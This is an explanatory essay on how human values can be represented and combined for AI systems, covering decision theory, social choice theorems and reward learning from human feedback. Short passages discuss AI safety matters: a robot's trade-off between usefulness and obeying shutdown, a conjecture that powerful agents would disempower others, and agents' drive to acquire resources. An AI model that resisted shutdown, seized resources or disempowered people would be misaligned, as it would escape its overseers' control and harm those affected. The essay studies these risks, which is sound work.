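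The set also answers a puzzle about gambles from the philosopher Caspar Hare, in which a coin toss decides her career. Under one contract she gets A+ if it lands heads and B+ if it lands tails. Under the other she gets B for heads and A for tails. The first contract surely looks better, since it gives her the same chances of each career with an extra £1,000. But however the coin lands, she has no preference between what the two contracts would give her. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, contrast two principles that disagree about this case. One requires her to prefer the gamble that offers the same chances of better outcomes. The other allows her to take any gamble that is guaranteed not to leave her with something she likes less. With the numbers in the table, the better-paid contract has the higher expected utility on both functions, 6 against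 5 on the pay-minded one and 5 against 4 on the music-minded one, so she should choose it.

Someone still has to decide which functions belong in the set. Any function that disagrees with the rest, however eccentric, can leave two options unranked. A designer can also make a hard choice look easy by leaving out an inconvenient function.

We could also keep completeness and give up continuity. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers a robot that should be useful but should also shut down when told to. It finds that if we simply add the value of obeying to the value of the task, the robot can't be both useful and obedient unless the preference about shutdown depends on which instruction the person gives. The paper therefore uses lexicographic utilities, which rank options by the more important value and use the other only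 to break ties, so no amount of finished work can make up for disobedience. But if nearly everything the robot does slightly changes the chance of disobedience, ties will be rare and the usefulness of its work will almost never count.

### When a reward signal is enough

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number called a reward after each step and learns to maximise the total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of these rewards, a claim he called the "reward hypothesis". In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold.

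They apply the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to histories, so that each history of what the agent observes and does has a utility. We could then define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises that utility. But this reward may depend on everything that happened earlier, and computing it would require a perfect memory. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, and it requires a fifth axiom. Suppose we put the same step t in front of two histories, A and B. The gap between them must change by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t:

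u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Bowling and colleagues state the axiom in terms of indifference between gambles, so that it doesn't presuppose utilities. They prove that a goal satisfies all five axioms if and only if each step t has a reward r(t) and a factor γ(t) such that u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every history h. For example, suppose history A has a utility of 10, history B has a utility of 4, and step t has a reward of 1 and a factor of 0.5. Putting t first changes the utilities to 6 for A and 3 for B, so the gap between them shrinks from 6 to 3.

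The factor is never negative, so a shared first step can shrink or remove a gap but can't reverse it. Someone who likes a varied diet violates this axiom, because she wants pasta for dinner if she had curry for lunch, and curry if she had pasta. Bowling and colleagues find the same violation in an example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), in which the goal is to take different actions in two situations. That paper showed that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward, and gave efficient algorithms for checking whether a particular task is one of them. A designer can often fix the problem by adding the relevant past to the description of the present, so that the diner's current state includes what she had for lunch.

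Memory won't help with every goal. Suppose a taxi company wants to maximize its expected fares while keeping its expected safety score at or above zero.

| Plan | Expected fares | Expected safety |
|---|---|---|
| Drive carefully | 5 | 0 |
| Drive fast | 10 | −1 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 1 |
| Even chance of driving carefully or staying parked | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Even chance of driving fast or staying parked | 5 | 0 |

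The company prefers careful driving to fast driving because fast driving breaks its limit on average risk. If we mix each option with an even chance of staying parked, both mixtures respect the limit and the one with fast driving earns more, so the company prefers that one. Adding the same chance of parking to both options has reversed its preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure and another that violates continuity. A limit on average risk is an ordinary goal for a company, but a designer who insists on a single reward would have to change that goal to satisfy independence.

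Bowling and colleagues don't claim that human goals satisfy the axioms. They mention Chang's example of justice and mercy as a possible failure of completeness, and they answer the evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour that pursues it. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the Lisbon problem worse, because we can then infer the wrong goal from behaviour even when a goal exists.

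### Principles that form a circle

The career and taxi examples involve competing goods. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has shown that principles about a single good, human welfare, can also conflict when the number of people varies. The computer scientist Eckersley uses several of Arrhenius's theorems in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. The simplest has four conditions, each of which applies when other things are equal.

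- Quality: at least one population of equally happy people with very high welfare is at least as good as any population whose members have very low positive welfare.
- Dominance Addition: making everyone in a population better off, and adding people whose lives are worth living, doesn't make things worse.
- Inequality Aversion: take any high, middle and low levels of welfare, and any population at the high level. There is some larger group at the low level such that it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to have the middle level.
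- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, the first population is better.

To see the conflict, let P be a population that satisfies Quality. The numbers are only for illustration.

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
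| Q | 1,000 people at 101 and 99,000 at 1 | 200,000 | 2 |
| R | 100,000 people at 2 | 200,000 | 2 |
| S | 100,000 people at 3 | 300,000 | 3 |

Everyone in P is better off in Q, and the people Q adds have lives worth living, so Q is at least as good as P by Dominance Addition. R has the same total welfare as Q, shared equally. By Inequality Aversion, R is at least as good as Q if the low group in Q is large enough, and we can suppose that 99,000 is enough. S is better than R by Egalitarian Dominance, so it is also better than P. But a welfare of 3 is still very low, so P is at least as good as S by Quality.

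Any function that gives each population a number must therefore violate one of the conditions. Adding up everyone's welfare violates Quality and leads to what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Averaging violates Dominance Addition, since it ranks Q far below P. It also leads to a worse result, the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding a tortured person can be better than adding many happy people. Adding a million people at 90 to P lowers the average to about 90, while adding one tortured person at −100 lowers it only to 99.8.

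Eckersley considers whether a weighted mixture of the two could help. Suppose we score a population by its total plus 10,000 times its average. P then scores 1.1 million and S scores 330,000, as Quality requires. But a hundred million people at 3 would score over 300 million, so the Repugnant Conclusion returns with a larger population. Training a system on human judgements doesn't avoid the theorem either, if it ends up with a complete ranking. Eckersley thinks the difficulty already affects government measures such as the quality-adjusted life years that Britain's National Health Service uses to weigh treatments.

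One response, which the theorem doesn't rule out, is to accept the conclusion that seems least bad. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, for example. Eckersley calls it irresponsible to build such a choice into a powerful system while people disagree so much about it.

### Leaving part of the ranking open

Eckersley prefers a ranking that leaves some pairs uncompared. If a principle requires P to be at least as good as S, it is "uncertainly satisfied" when the ranking doesn't compare the two, and violated only when S ranks above P. He proves that if no principle in such a circle is violated, at least two must be uncertainly satisfied.

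Suppose we try to leave only Quality uncertain. The other three principles hold, so Q is at least as good as P, R is at least as good as Q, and S is better than R. By transitivity, S is better than P, which contradicts our assumption that the ranking doesn't compare P with S. The same reasoning applies whichever principle we choose, because the other three always imply a ranking of the two populations we wanted to leave unranked.

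Refusing to compare P with Q, and P with S, is enough to let us keep the other two principles. Broome has defended a view of this sort, on which adding a person whose welfare lies in a vague middle range makes a population neither definitely better nor definitely worse. Parfit hoped to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion in a similar way.

A raise of £3,000 was enough to settle the choice of career, but these gaps must persist however large S becomes, because ranking S above P at any size would violate Quality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang finds such persistence implausible in general, though she thinks it might hold for populations like these.

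Eckersley also considers a system that gives probabilities, such as a 70% chance that one outcome is better than another. Suppose it gives each of the three principles in the chain from P to S the same probability v of being violated. The chain can fail only if one of its links does, so it fails with probability at most 3v. The probability that S is better than P, which would violate Quality, is therefore at least 1 − 3v. The largest of the four violation probabilities is as small as possible when 1 − 3v = v, so v = 1/4. In general, if n + 1 principles form a circle, at least one must be violated with probability 1/(n + 1) or more.

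The bound limits how confident the system can be in all the principles at once, but it doesn't determine how to divide the doubt among them. A system that is certain Quality is false and certain the rest are true also satisfies the bound. Giving each principle a quarter of the doubt makes sense only if we have no reason to trust one more than another.

### Acting when the ranking is silent

An incomplete ranking may describe someone's values correctly and still not tell an agent what to do. Spizzirri argues that systems with several objectives only postpone the problem, because they must still select one option when they act. They can apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person. A hidden weighting brings back the common measure that Berlin denied. In Spizzirri's view, a system that chooses arbitrarily can no longer be said to follow human values, and asking a person every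 time is too slow for a system that makes many decisions.

Eckersley acknowledges the difficulty and suggests that the agent could do nothing, ask for human supervision, choose at random, search harder for an option that is clearly better, treat the unranked options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. He calls none of these ideal. If the agent has probabilities for which option is best, it could take the most likely one when that option's probability is far enough above the next one's, and otherwise ask for supervision.

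Treating unranked options as equal is a mistake, as the small-improvement argument shows, because an agent that does so consistently will end up preferring A+ to B. Doing nothing is also an option, and the ranking may put it below both A and B. An agent that chooses at random can trade A for B and then B for A−, unless it remembers what it has turned down.

Spizzirri's complaint about arbitrary choices seems too strong for a single decision. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished choosing an option that is at least as good as every alternative from choosing one that is not worse than any alternative. An agent that follows the second, weaker rule may pick law or music arbitrarily, but it will never pick A when A+ is available, so its values still rule out many choices. The complaint is more convincing for millions of decisions. If a content-moderation system repeatedly chooses between free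 expression and users' safety, its choices will imply a rate at which it trades one for the other, whether or not anyone chose that rate.

Eckersley hopes that uncertainty will also make powerful agents less dangerous. He offers two conjectures without proving them. The first, the "totalitarian convergence conjecture", is that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will try to disempower other agents in all or almost all cases. The second, the "pluralistic non-convergence conjecture", is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't do so unless the others are a probable threat to a wide range of objectives. His reason is that an agent that isn't sure what is best has less cause to stop others from acting on their own views.

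The second conjecture is doubtful if we represent uncertainty by a set of utility functions. The functions, like the goals of Omohundro's agents, could assign different values to every final outcome and still all rank the agent having more resources above it having fewer. The agent would then clearly prefer to take them. Eckersley's exception might cover this case, since a competitor for resources threatens many objectives at once, but with an exception that broad, the conjecture would hardly apply to the conflicts that people worry about most.

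## Combining many people's values into one function

Even if every person had a complete utility function, somebody would still have to combine those functions into one. They would have to decide how much information to ask each person for, how to put different people's answers on a common scale, and what to do with the resulting numbers.

### When people give only rankings

A function that combines many people's values must at least rank the options, and majority voting can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose one voter ranks A above B above C, a second ranks B above C above A, and a third ranks C above A above B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. This violates transitivity, so no utility function can represent them. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

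In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other procedures for deriving a social ranking from individual rankings have the same kind of problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the modern form of his conditions for such procedures.

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works whatever rankings people submit.
- Social ordering: the result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
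- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking puts it higher.
- Non-dictatorship: nobody's preferences automatically become the social ones.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

If there are three or more options, no procedure satisfies all five.

A short argument rules out the fairest procedures, those that treat all voters alike and all options alike. With three voters, independence forces such a procedure to handle every two-to-one split the same way. If the majority wins, Condorcet's voters produce a circle, and if the minority wins, they produce the same circle in reverse. The only other possibility is a tie. Suppose two voters rank A above C above B, and the third ranks B above A above C. Then A ties with B, and B ties with C, so A must tie with C, even though all three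 voters prefer A to C. Arrow's theorem also rules out procedures that treat voters or options unequally, except dictatorship.

Most familiar voting methods give up independence. In the Borda count with four options, each voter gives four points to her favourite, three to the next, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives an example with fifteen voters. One ranks the options y, x, z, w, six rank them x, z, w, y, and eight rank them z, x, y, w. Option z wins with 52 points to 51 for x. If the first voter submits x, y, w, z instead, x wins by 52 to 51. No voter's ranking of x against z has changed, but the first voter, who prefers x to z, has gained by lying. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if voters may hold any preferences and three or more options can win, every rule that always picks a single winner either has a dictator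 or sometimes lets a voter gain by submitting a false ballot.

Independence may be too strict. The political scientist Gerry Mackie points out that it forbids us to use voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to rank Al Gore and George W. Bush, even though all three were on the ballot in 2000. The economist Maskin (2024) also argues in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* that the condition is unjustifiably strong, and that the impossibility disappears if the condition is suitably modified.

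Majority voting among an odd number of voters always yields a ranking without cycles if the voters can place the options on the same line and each likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite. This condition is plausible for tax rates, but much less plausible for the whole of people's values, which don't differ along a single line.

Rankings also leave out things that most people consider relevant. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and someone proposes to take money from Peter and give it to Paul. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. Their preferences would be the same if Paul were the rich one and wanted another Bugatti, so someone who sees only the rankings can't tell the two cases apart.

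### What utilities add

Asking people for cardinal utilities relaxes independence. The social ranking of two options can then depend on how strongly each person prefers one to the other, not just on which one they prefer.

This alone doesn't help, as the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970. Arrow's impossibility result still holds if changing the arbitrary zero and unit of one person's utility function must not affect the social ranking. To escape it, we need some way to compare different people's utilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any of several comparisons is enough: who is better off, whose gain is larger, or who is above some fixed zero.

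In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi seemed to derive a rule from much weaker assumptions. He supposed that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the social preferences satisfy them too. He also supposed that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent as well. From these premises he proved that the social utility function W is a weighted sum of the individual ones, apart from an arbitrary constant:

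W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

If society also follows every unanimous preference, we can take all the weights to be positive. The theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to outcomes, but people who disagree about the facts assign different ones.

Two people and two coin tosses are enough to show why the utilities add up. Write W(1, 0) for the social utility of an outcome that gives the first person a utility of 1 and the second a utility of 0, and set W(0, 0) to 0. A coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives each person an expected utility of one half. So does a coin toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0). Both people are indifferent between the two tosses, so society must be too:

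½W(1, 0) + ½W(0, 1) = ½W(1, 1) + ½W(0, 0)

It follows that W(1, 1) = W(1, 0) + W(0, 1). What the two people contribute simply adds up.

Someone who cares about equality may object that the first toss is certain to leave one person with nothing, while the second is certain to leave the two equal. The economist Peter Diamond raised a related objection in 1967. If two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, tossing a coin for it seems better than handing it to either of them. But the toss can't have a higher expected utility than both of its outcomes. Diamond concluded that society need not satisfy the independence axiom for lotteries, even if individuals should.

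Sen objected that the theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism even if we accept all its premises. Utilitarians add up well-being, while Harsanyi adds up numbers that represent preferences between gambles. Suppose two people's well-being can range from 0 to 100, and both are so cautious that their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their well-being. A policy that gives one of them 100 and the other 0 produces total well-being of 100 and total utility of 10. A policy that gives each of them 36 produces total well-being of 72 and total utility of 12. With equal weights, Harsanyi's function has a higher value for the second policy, but a utilitarian prefers the first. A utilitarian could reply that utilities derived from gambles are the only sensible measure of well-being, but the theorem doesn't include that premise.

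### Choosing the weights

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling someone's utility function and halving her weight leaves W unchanged, so a weight means nothing until we fix the scale of the function it multiplies. A normalisation is a convention for fixing that scale. One sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, so that everyone has the same range. Another gives everyone the same standard deviation, which measures how far a person's utilities typically lie from their average.

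Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing one of four flats to rent together. Ana loves flat W and cares little about the rest, while Ben likes X and Y equally and dislikes the other two. Their utilities already have equal range. We equalise the standard deviations by dividing Ana's utilities by 0.426 and Ben's by 0.5.

| Flat | Ana | Ben | Sum, equal range | Sum, equal standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
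| W | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.35 |
| X | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 | 2.12 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X wins under the first convention and W wins under the second, though the two people are the same. W wins when Ana's weight is more than about 5% higher than Ben's, and equalizing the standard deviations makes it about 17% higher.

The second scale also depends on which flats are on the list. Suppose Ana and Ben see a fifth flat, V, which Ana values at 0.95 and Ben at 0. Nobody would choose V, because W is better for Ana and no worse for Ben. But adding a second flat that Ana likes spreads out her utilities, so her standard deviation rises to 0.470, while Ben's falls to 0.490. The sums become 2.13 for W and 2.15 for X, so including V changes the choice from W to X.

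Adding V doesn't change how equal range scores the other flats, because V lies between Ana's best and worst flats, but adding an extreme option does. Suppose the agent offers a flat that Ana values at 0 and Ben at −1. Ben's utilities now run from −1 to 1, and rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 raises his value for W from 0 to 0.5. W then scores 1.5 and X still scores 1.05, so Ben loses the flat he wanted because the agent added one he would hate.

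For two people and a few flats, we could settle this by fixing the list in advance. But a universal function has to cover every possible outcome, so to equalise range, we would need to know the best and worst things that could happen to each person. To equalise standard deviation, we would also need to decide how to count outcomes, since describing one kind of outcome in finer detail gives it more influence.

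Either convention may wrongly treat people as equal, for example by giving the same range to someone in agony and someone who is mildly bored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two further difficulties with tying the scale to people's most and least preferred options: a person with expensive tastes needs more to reach the top of her scale, and someone who has learned to expect little reaches it easily. Resources such as income or housing are easier to compare, but a function that counts only resources doesn't combine what people want.

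### Sums, products and the worst off

Instead of adding people's utilities, we could multiply them, a rule economists call Nash welfare, or rank each option by the utility of the person who does worst. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on combining human feedback, gives an example in which the rules differ. One chatbot answer gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but the first answer ranks higher under both other rules. Its product for one person from each half is 4 rather than 3, and its lowest utility is 2 rather than 1.

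These rules need different information. The next table shows which of the original four flats wins after changes that don't affect anyone's preferences.

| Numbers used | Sum | Product | Worst-off rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | X | X | X |
| Ana's utilities doubled | W | X | X |
| 1 added to each of Ben's utilities | X | W | W |

Ranking options by the sum of utilities depends on the size of each person's unit but not on the zero, and the reverse is true for the product. The worst-off rule requires knowing who is worse off, so it generally depends on both, although doubling Ana's utilities makes no difference here. Bargaining theorists often set the zero at what each person would get without an agreement. That works for two friends who could rent separately, but a person who depends on others for everything would start with very little.

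When applied to expected utilities, the product and the worst-off rule also rank compromises by lot highly. A coin toss between W and X gives Ana an expected utility of 0.525 and Ben one of 0.5. The toss scores about 0.26 by the product and 0.5 by the worst-off rule, while X scores only 0.05 by either. The sum still ranks X higher, by 1.05 to 1.025. The other two rules rank the toss above both of its outcomes, as Diamond wanted, which violates one of Harsanyi's premises.

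Further conditions can narrow the choice of rule. In 1978 Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers assumed that we can compare people's levels of welfare as well as their gains, but that the welfare scale has no fixed zero. They also required equal treatment, respect for unanimity, some concern for the worse off, and indifference to people who have nothing at stake. These conditions leave only two kinds of rule, the sum and a version of the worst-off rule that breaks ties by comparing the next worst off. The product fails because adding the same constant to everyone's utility can change how it ranks outcomes.

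### Choosing without knowing who you are

Some defenders of each remaining rule appeal to the same thought experiment, in which people choose the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which place in it they will have. Harsanyi thought a rational person would assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise average utility. John Rawls, who made the veil famous, denied that the choosers could rely on such probabilities, and thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. If one society gives its two members utilities of 10 and 2, and another gives them 5 and 4, Harsanyi's chooser picks the first and Rawls's reasoning favours the second.

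In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel applied the veil of ignorance to AI by asking which principles people would choose for AI systems if they didn't know their place in society or their moral beliefs. Hiding their beliefs keeps people from simply choosing the morality they already have. Gabriel suggested that they would want safe systems under human control, and might insist that the technology benefit the worst off. These are principles rather than a utility function, and someone still has to decide what a system should do when the principles conflict.

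Gabriel and Geoff Keeling later argued that we should align AI with principles that come from a fair process, since people will go on disagreeing about values. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but replies that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. That is correct, but moving the problem could still be worthwhile, because people who can't agree on a religion have often agreed on how to hold an election.

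### Combining what people would want on reflection

Another approach is to improve the preferences before combining them. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI system should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. The system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act on these extrapolated wishes where they agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

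The proposal has an extrapolation step and a combination step. Extrapolation might settle many disputes that depend on ignorance or haste. For example, two people who disagree about vaccination policy only because one has misread the evidence may agree once both understand it. But reflection may also preserve real disagreements or create new ones, as in Forethought's comparison with a long walk.

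If the wishes still differ after reflection, combining them raises all the problems described so far. Condorcet's three voters could keep their rankings however long they reflected, and Arrow's theorem applies to their refined preferences as much as to the original ones. Acting only where everyone agrees avoids cyclic rankings, but it produces a partial order that may rank very few options against each other. If near-agreement is enough, someone has to decide how near it must be and how much a strong objection from a few people counts.

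Extrapolating people's values also involves choices. A person might reach different views depending on what she read first and whom she talked to, so "what she would want" may have several answers. In a related problem that Großmann calls performative target shift, an AI system's actions change the values by which people will later judge it. An AI system meant to discover what people would agree on could produce that agreement by helping them reflect.

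### Human feedback as an election

Developers of language models already combine people's values, usually without naming a rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer trains a reward model to give each answer a number that predicts these choices, and then trains the language model to produce answers with high numbers. The usual reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b is

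e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

where r is the reward. This makes sense if annotators are noisy judges of a single truth. If they actually want different things, the fitted reward is a compromise between them.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the compromise is the Borda count. If the model's predicted chance of an answer beating the others is too low on average, raising that answer's reward improves the fit. At the best fit, the average predicted chance therefore equals the average share of annotators who actually prefer the answer to each of the others. This share is the answer's Borda score on a different scale. Since the predicted chance rises with the reward, an answer with a higher Borda score gets a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can assign each answer any reward. Halpern and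 colleagues trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count amounts to a normalisation. It replaces each person's utility for an option with the option's percentile in that person's ranking, and averages the percentiles. If Ana and Ben compared every pair of the original flats, and a tie counted as half a win, X would get 4.5 wins, W 3.5, Y 3 and Z 1. Ana's gap of 0.95 between W and X counts as one place, just as a gap of 0.01 would.

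The method inherits the weaknesses of the Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, but red wins the Borda count with 7 points to 6 for blue and 2 for green. A rule is Condorcet consistent if it always selects the option that beats every other by majority, when there is one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists violations of Condorcet consistency among the known failures of this kind of training. The Borda count also violates Arrow's independence condition in this example, because blue would win by three to two if green, which nobody ranks first, were removed.

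Near-copies can also change the result. If navy joins the list and everyone ranks it just below blue, blue gets 11 points and red gets 9. Blue now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. This matters for language models because they generate many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives less weight to answers resembling many others, but someone has to decide when two answers count as similar. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the model. According to the review, this produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Under that rule, blue wins even when navy is not on the list.

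Ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences can hurt minorities. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions, and ask whether it should mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from poor families. Suppose 80% of users come from richer families and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2, but 80% of users prefer an answer without it. In general, no amount of data on which answer users prefer can reveal the mistake, because populations with different average utilities can produce identical comparisons. But counting intensity gives more influence to whoever has the most extreme preferences, a danger that Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge.

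They also tested what happens when developers pool judgements made for different purposes. In a public dataset, some comparisons recorded which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They trained reward models on each part and on the whole, then tested the models on pairs of safe and harmful answers to prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time. The one trained on harmlessness did so 3.7% of the time, but was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers to ordinary questions. The combined model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, a rate nobody had chosen. A variant that predicted a range of scores for each answer, and compared answers by the low end of that range, reduced this to 13.4% with little loss of helpfulness.

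### When unanimity fails

The Borda count at least respects unanimity. A practical reward model may not, because it has to score answers outside its training data using features they share with other answers. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. It proves that fitting such a model with the Bradley–Terry method, or with a wide class of similar methods, can rank answer B above answer A even when every annotator prefers A.

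An example adapted from the start of their proof shows how this happens. Suppose the features are formality and accuracy, and annotators compare three answers. Answer A has 2 points for formality and 1 for accuracy, B has 1 point for each, and C has none. Six in ten annotators rank A first, B second and C third. The rest also value accuracy, but dislike formality so much that they rank the answers in the reverse order.

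Every comparison splits 60 to 40, so the best fit puts B's reward halfway between the other two. Going from B to A adds a point of formality, while going from C to B adds a point of formality and a point of accuracy. Because both steps raise the reward by the same amount, a point of accuracy must be worth nothing.

Suppose there are two more answers, D and E, and E is one point more accurate and one point less formal than D. Everyone could prefer E, because the larger group cares more about accuracy than formality and the smaller group wants more accuracy and less formality. But the fitted model scores D higher because it rewards formality and ignores accuracy. The unanimous votes for E won't correct this if comparisons among the first three answers greatly outnumber those between D and E. The theorem doesn't depend on such lopsided data, and the failure can occur even when annotators compare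 every pair equally often.

The same methods fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires the model to reproduce the majority's ranking whenever the pairwise majorities form a consistent ranking and the model can express it. Ge and colleagues construct a rule that satisfies both this condition and unanimity. They add unanimity as a constraint on the Copeland rule, because in their setting any rule that uses only majorities will sometimes violate it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a simpler fix from Hollender and Kraiczy's *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), which shows that reweighting the Bradley–Terry method can enforce both conditions.

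### Giving up the single score

None of these repairs helps when the majorities form a circle, because every reward function has to break the circle somewhere. A maximal lottery avoids this by choosing among the options at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery beats it on average. For Condorcet's three voters, it gives each option a probability of one third. If one option beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it, so for the five people and their colours it picks blue. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a lottery without fitting a reward first. The result is a rule for the model's behaviour but not a utility function, because maximising a function with a single best option never requires randomising.

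Halpern and colleagues report a comparison of how much average utility standard reward training and Nash learning can lose. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and η measures how reliably annotators pick the answer they like better. In the worst case, when η is large, the best possible average utility is at least about η times what standard reward training achieves. For Nash learning the ratio is at most about η/2, and no method can guarantee a lower ratio if each annotator makes only one comparison. More reliable annotators make the problem worse because someone who always picks the answer she prefers reveals only her ranking. If she sometimes picked the other answer, her inconsistency would show that she hardly cares which one she gets.

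With only one comparison from each annotator, a developer can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split evenly into two groups with strong opposing preferences. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to work out what kinds of people the population contains. The developer could then maximise the sum or product of their utilities, or the utility of the worst off. Under a Bradley–Terry model of choice, however, more consistent choices imply stronger preferences, so a decisive annotator counts as caring more than a hesitant one. This is another convention for comparing people, and it could be wrong about someone who hesitates because the choice matters to her.

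## Combining people who also disagree about the facts

People who have to share a government, a company or an AI system often disagree about what will happen as well as what they want. Harsanyi's weighted sum assumes that they agree on the probabilities. When they don't, using it can leave all of them worse off, by their own estimates, than another available choice would.

Suppose Alice and Bob own a machine that will divide one unit of some good between them after a coin toss, and each person's utility is the share he or she receives. Alice thinks the coin has a 90% chance of landing heads, and Bob thinks it has a 10% chance. Any division that ignores the coin gives them expected shares that sum to 1, such as a half each. If the machine gives everything to Alice on heads and everything to Bob on tails, each expects a share of 0.9 by their own probabilities. Both prefer this to an even split,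 although neither cares about the coin toss for its own sake.

### Weights that move

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what all such arrangements have in common, and Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give the same result. They consider policies, which tell the machine what to do after every possible series of observations. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one person and worse for no one, where each person judges by his or her own beliefs. They prove that for every such policy there are starting weights w_A and w_B such that, after observing o, the machine chooses the action a that maximises

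w_A × P_A(o) × E_A[u_A | o, a] + w_B × P_B(o) × E_B[u_B | o, a]

Here P_A(o) is the probability Alice had assigned to those observations, and E_A[u_A | o, a] is the utility she would now expect from the action. So the machine uses each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that person, and it multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the machine has since observed.

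The proof uses the fact that, if the machine can choose among policies at random, every Pareto optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, with weights w_A and w_B and each utility calculated from that person's own beliefs. In the coin example, Alice's expected utility is 0.9 times her share on heads plus 0.1 times her share on tails, and Bob's is the reverse. The machine can choose the best division for heads without considering tails, and in that choice Alice's share has weight 0.9w_A and Bob's has weight 0.1w_B. If both had given heads the same probability, both weights would be multiplied by the same number, which would leave their ratio unchanged, as with Harsanyi's fixed weights.

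The next table starts from equal weights and assumes that neither person's opinion of the coin changes.

| Tosses so far | Probability Alice gave | Probability Bob gave | Alice's weight to Bob's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Heads | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 to 1 |
| Heads, heads | 0.81 | 0.01 | 81 to 1 |
| Heads, heads, tails | 0.081 | 0.009 | 9 to 1 |

At 81 to 1, the machine would deny Bob a gain of 80 to give Alice a gain of 1.

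A machine with equal fixed weights could still carry out the original bet, but only by accident, because it ranks every division of the good equally and can break ties in any way. Critch and Russell's own example rules this out. Alice and Bob will share a cake, and each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each has an expected value of 27, compared with 20 from splitting it. But a machine with fixed weights splits the cake unless one person has at least twice the other's weight. Above that ratio, it gives that person the whole cake whatever its colour, so no fixed weights give both people an expected value of 27.

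### What the machine values

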